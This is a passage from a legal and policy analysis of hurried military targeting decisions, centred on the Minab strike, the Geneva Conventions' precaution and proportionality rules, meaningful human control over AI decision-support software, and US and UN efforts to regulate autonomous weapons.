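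He accepts that a few bunkers watched for years are easier targets than those on a long list, and that no military can plan every battle in advance. The strike he uses as a model is also carried out by human crews, so it supports making judgements early rather than autonomous weapons as such.

Minab is an awkward example for Oktenli, because people had judged that site in advance too. He blames a targeting cycle compressed to seconds, but the site's entry had gone out of date years before. His demand for a compulsory check is sound, but the simpler reason for it is that a judgement made in advance is reliable only while the facts behind it stay the same.

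For fixed military sites, those facts usually change slowly. An enrichment plant under a mountain will not become a school, and a recent image can confirm that a naval base is still in use as one. The weapon then has only to find the right place. It could also be allowed to abort the strike. Some experts whom Kramer describes think weapons should be required to carry AI, because a shell or an ordinary bomb cannot detect what it will hit. A missile that compared the view below with its target file might have turned away from the football pitch and painted walls at Minab. If it aborted wrongly, the attacker would lose a missile, which is much less serious than striking the wrong target. However, an enemy could try to protect an arms depot by painting a football pitch on its roof.

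Incoming missiles leave people the least time to decide and are in some ways the best case for using a machine. A missile cannot surrender, and its speed and course provide much of the evidence of what it is. Navies have used automatic guns against missiles for decades. Officers can write a rule in the morning that separates missiles from everything else in the sky, but the other traffic changes, and by night their own jets may be returning with faulty transponders. They would have to close the airspace to civilians and keep revising the limits as aircraft left and returned. Ballistic missiles are usually easier than cruise missiles to distinguish from aircraft by speed and path, though a Patriot unit once mistook a US Navy jet for a ballistic missile.

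In a town, circumstances can change faster than people can revise a weapon's targeting rules. A fighter may drop his rifle and raise his hands, or a family may come back for its belongings. People can limit a weapon to certain streets and hours, but that protects civilians only if they stay away from those streets during those hours. Once the drones have cut their communication links, nobody can update their instructions when a family returns. A stricter rule would let the machine attack only people it detects shooting. It would miss most fighters but might spare more civilians than a terrified recruit in the same place would. However, it would also kill a guard shooting at robbers to protect a food lorry.

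## What does the law expect of a hurried decision?

The law of war places duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, whether a person or a machine identifies the target. The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They set no minimum time for a decision, but what the attackers could have checked in the time they had is legally relevant.

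### Distinction, doubt and precautions

The protocol's rule of distinction allows forces to attack combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives, but not other civilians or their property. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis of the Minab strike, points out that this phrase requires an up-to-date assessment. A barracks that has become a school is no longer a lawful target, even if a database still lists it as a barracks.

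Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 makes a similar presumption about places that civilians normally use, such as houses and schools. Neither article defines how much doubt is needed for the presumption to apply. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption about people applied only to substantial doubt that remained after an assessment, and did not override a commander's duty to protect the troops under their command.

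These presumptions protect civilians only if someone has a doubt. Someone reviewing a mostly accurate list may have none, and the operator who reported a diving F-14 to the captain of the *Vincennes* seems to have had none either.

Article 57 therefore matters more to a hurried decision, because it requires attackers to look for evidence. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. They must also take constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation. States usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Orenstein counts the available time and resources among those circumstances. The protocol's definition of an attack also covers defensive fire, so an air-defence crew with a minute to decide has the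 same duty as a planning staff with a month, although the crew can do far less to meet it.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and Britain. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign, so the treaty itself did not bind the three main parties to the 2026 war. They still have to follow customary law, the rules that states accept through their practice. Orenstein regards the definition of a military objective and the duty to take precautions as part of customary law.

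Whether customary law includes a presumption of civilian status has been more controversial. The Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* said it did not. A July 2023 revision reversed this position and told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates they are military objectives. It sets no percentage for how convincing the information must be. An outdated database entry also counts as information, so the presumption would have helped at Minab only if someone had checked the entry.

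### When is a mistake lawful?

Courts try to judge a decision by what the person knew when making it. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic destroyed homes and other property across northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that the destruction had probably been unnecessary. But it acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have concluded, from the information he had, that it was urgently needed.

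The law usually expects a decision to be reasonable as well as honest. In the 2003 case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out how to judge attacks that might cause excessive civilian casualties. The test was what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. By this standard, a commander need not know everything that investigators discover later, but cannot ignore information that is available at the time.

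The standard can still be lenient. In September 2009 the German colonel Georg Klein ordered US jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz, and the strike killed dozens of civilians. An informant had repeatedly assured him that only insurgents were there. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a compensation claim in 2016, partly because it thought he had used the sources open to him and could not have recognised the civilians. Yet the tankers were stuck on a sandbank, and Klein had turned down the American crews' suggestion to fly low over the crowd as a warning.

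Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake prevents a breach of the law or only reduces the blame for one. Orenstein describes the rule of distinction as objective, meaning that the target must actually be military, but adds that the United States considers an attack lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. A sincere but negligent belief would not make the attack lawful. The table follows Orenstein's analysis and shows why calling a case like Minab a "mistake" does not settle whether the attack was lawful.

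| Possible finding | What someone has to show | Does an honest mistake prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of distinction | The target was civilian | In the US view, only if it was reasonable |
| Breach of the duty to take precautions | Attackers left out a feasible check | No |
| War crime under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | Someone intended to attack a civilian object | Yes, even if it was negligent |
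| Dereliction of duty under US military law | A service member neglected a duty they knew of or should have known of | Not if neglect caused it |

According to Lawfare, senior US officials said after the strike that the US would not "deliberately target" a school. If true, this is a good answer to the charge of intentionally attacking civilians, but not to the charge of failing to check the target. Within two weeks of the strike, Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed such a failure.

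Orenstein thought in March that a war-crimes prosecution would probably fail because nobody in the chain of command appeared to have known about the school. A commander who ignored a clear warning might still be responsible, but at the time there was no evidence of such a warning. Later reports that commanders had bypassed alerts about old intelligence weaken this part of the analysis. However, a commander who ignores a general alert about old entries does not necessarily know that a particular building is a school. The UN mission that found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime may have applied a different standard. The Galić tribunal, for example, accepted recklessness as well as intent.

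Dereliction of duty is easier to prove, and Orenstein considers it the more realistic charge. But a prosecutor would need to link the failure to a particular person, which is difficult when one agency maintains an entry, another uses it, and a lawyer reviews the result without new evidence.

### Who set the deadline?

Commanders can create the time pressure they later offer as an excuse, and the law has no explicit rule for this. A useful comparison is between a ship under attack and a staff approving a target list.

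| | Object approaching a ship | Building on a pre-war list |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the deadline | Mostly the attacker | Mostly the commander planning the strike |
| Cost of waiting | The crew may die | Usually a later strike |
| Feasible checks | Radar, transponder, radio warnings, a second operator | New images, public records, local knowledge |

The crew of the *Vincennes* had a strong claim that many checks were not feasible, though reading the altitude on a console took only a moment. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, but the two governments settled in 1996, so the judges never decided how far lack of time excused the mistake. The United States paid compensation to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

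The claim is much weaker for Minab. Orenstein finds it hard to reconcile relying on years-old intelligence with a duty to do everything feasible, because the United States was able to gather newer intelligence on the site.

An officer who has five minutes for each file may have done all that anyone could in that time. But Article 57 also applies to those who plan an attack, and planners decide how many targets to put on the list, how many reviewers to assign and when to begin. Lack of time may therefore excuse the officer without excusing the commander who caused it. If responsibility did not move up the chain of command, a military could reduce its legal duties by giving its reviewers less time.

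A commander could argue that feasibility includes military considerations, and that postponing the first day's strikes on Iran would have given its forces time to hide missiles and fire them. That is a serious reason to strike the missiles on schedule, but it does not justify striking every old entry on the same day, since the staff could have attacked the sites they had checked and left the rest for later. The argument is strongest for targets that are dangerous and about to move, unlike a former naval building with no new evidence of military use.

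General international law treats other self-inflicted emergencies similarly. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency. This is only an analogy, because the plea excuses a breach, while time pressure at Minab would affect whether there was a breach. No international court seems to have decided how time pressure affects that question when the attacker chose the wartime pace.

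The duty continues after the first missile. Orenstein wants investigators to find out whether anyone reassessed the target between the impacts at Minab, or whether the later missiles followed a preset plan. If they followed a preset plan, the planners had left no time for anyone to learn from the first impact.

### A casualty estimate and a reasonable commander

The rule of proportionality also prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Dorsey (2025), a lawyer at Utrecht University, worries in *Proportionality under Pressure* that software will turn this judgement into arithmetic. Dorsey describes the reasonable commander as someone trained and competent who weighs the circumstances of each attack.

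Some militaries already use a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", the number of expected civilian deaths below which an officer can approve a strike without asking a superior. Dorsey fears that officers will treat this number as if it were the legal limit. Software can add to the problem by producing an estimate before the commander has thought about the case. If it predicts two deaths, the commander may start from two and adjust too little when a report mentions a family in the building, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Commanders who repeatedly accept such estimates may also lose the skill of making their own.

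Dorsey offers no experiment on commanders. An estimate can also make an officer consider people they would otherwise overlook. A cutoff of zero would send every strike with an expected civilian death to a higher headquarters. But the concern about skill shows a weakness in the legal standard. If most trained commanders come to rely on software and spend two minutes on each case, a court that looks to ordinary professional practice may consider two minutes reasonable.

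Proportionality also cannot correct a wrong identification. As Orenstein notes, an officer who believed that the Minab building was an unoccupied military facility could have expected few civilian deaths and found the strike proportionate. Spending two more hours on the casualty estimate would not have helped if nobody had questioned what the building was.

### Meaningful human control over software that only advises

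The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in debates about autonomous weapons after the British campaign group Article 36 promoted it in 2013. Campaigners wanted to rule out cases where a person presses a button without understanding what will happen. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that the requirement should also cover decision-support systems, because a person can approve a machine's advice without being able to judge it.

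They distinguish between inherent and induced scarcity of time. Nuclear early warning is their example of inherent scarcity, since a missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Software might detect the missile sooner, but officers would then have to check that the software was right. If the software saved three minutes and the check took five, they would have two minutes less to decide.

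Amoroso and colleagues give Israel's reported use of targeting software in Gaza as an example of induced scarcity. One source told *+972* that production rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and another said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues also point out that a reviewer who wrongly overrides the software will take the blame personally, while one who follows it can blame the machine.

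They conclude that the reported practices broke the duty to take precautions. This would follow if officers routinely approved people as targets after 20 seconds and skipped checks they could have made, but the Israeli military disputes those accounts. The three scholars also infer from the reported 10 per cent error rate that Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking unlawful targets. That inference is less convincing by itself, because a force that attacks thousands of targets can be almost certain of making some mistakes even with an error rate of 1 per cent. The rate matters legally because a commander who knows about it has a stronger reason to order further checks.

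Amoroso and his co-authors propose that the people who decide must be able to assess whether the software's conclusions are true, form a considered judgement about its advice, foresee the likely effects of following that advice, and reject it. Designers would slow the process at the most serious decisions, commanders would define who is responsible for what, and training would teach scepticism as well as procedure. They would prefer a treaty but would settle for rules in national military manuals.

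This comes close to a test of review quality, because an inspector could ask what evidence the reviewer had seen and whether the reviewer was free to say no, but it has no passing mark. A military could make it a full test by planting known errors in training lists and recording how many the reviewers find at normal working speed. Existing tests of AI models are a poor substitute. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) explains that they reveal little about how people use the models under stress in a military hierarchy.

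### The military case for speed

Officers who favour faster targeting have a humanitarian argument as well as a military one. A crew that finds a missile launcher in time can save the people its missile would have killed, and those people may outnumber the civilians whom a hurried strike puts at risk. A force that waits may also have to fight for longer. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for immediate policy attention to autonomy, but accepts that there is a serious case for software that speeds up a military's decisions relative to its enemy's. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar case to senators in April, listing "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives an advantage (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*).

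Retired officers who support these tools may still want people to make the decisions. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can search large amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI controlling it. Amoroso and his co-authors would answer that an overloaded reviewer can have very little control even when AI is only supporting the kill chain.

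Supporters of the existing law can also point out that a fixed minimum time for review would be crude. A ten-minute wait would be fatal for a crew facing a missile and unnecessary before a strike on a naval base that analysts had checked that morning. A reviewer could also let the ten minutes pass without opening the file. Article 57 avoids these problems because it requires more checking whenever more is feasible.

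That flexibility is a good reason not to set a fixed number of minutes in a treaty. But it also makes the duty hard to enforce when a military does not publish how long reviews took or what reviewers looked at. Rules requiring such records would still let crews act quickly in an emergency, and would let investigators check whether time was really short.

### Directive 3000.09 and the hearing in Congress

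The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It also requires realistic testing, training, and displays that trained operators can readily understand. Autonomous weapons generally need special approval from senior officials, but the directive exempts some defensive weapons that a person supervises, such as those a crewed ship uses against sudden or massed missile attacks.

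The directive does not define "appropriate" by a minimum time, and it has no test of how many errors an operator should be able to catch. It covers weapons, so software that recommends targets to an officer largely falls outside it.

President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether a new version has taken effect. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego had asked Hegseth how the revision would guard against the risks of autonomous weapons and AI targeting recommendations (DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). A defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting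 and Planning*, one analyst called this a "big change".

At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their testimony may influence the bill, but it imposes no duty on commanders. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026, *Questions for Congress*) were still urging lawmakers to ask the Pentagon what protections it had against civilian harm.

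### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A draft from December 2025 refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*). During 2025 the chair of the talks was still asking what should determine the amount and timing of that judgement, and whether people could exercise it before the weapon chose a target (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

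The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but its members did not all agree on the force of the wording. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate says that the report's references to human judgement and control create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Shortly before the vote, a Peruvian diplomat proposed treaty negotiations, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, and a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate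 on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. One campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

The conference instead told the expert group to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and left open whether it would be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate (ICRC (2026)). The decision sets no minimum time for human judgement and no test of the quality of that judgement.

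The drafters could still add such a test, but it might not apply to decisions like the one at Minab, because the talks concern weapons that act without human intervention. An officer who approves a target from Maven's list has intervened, even if only briefly.
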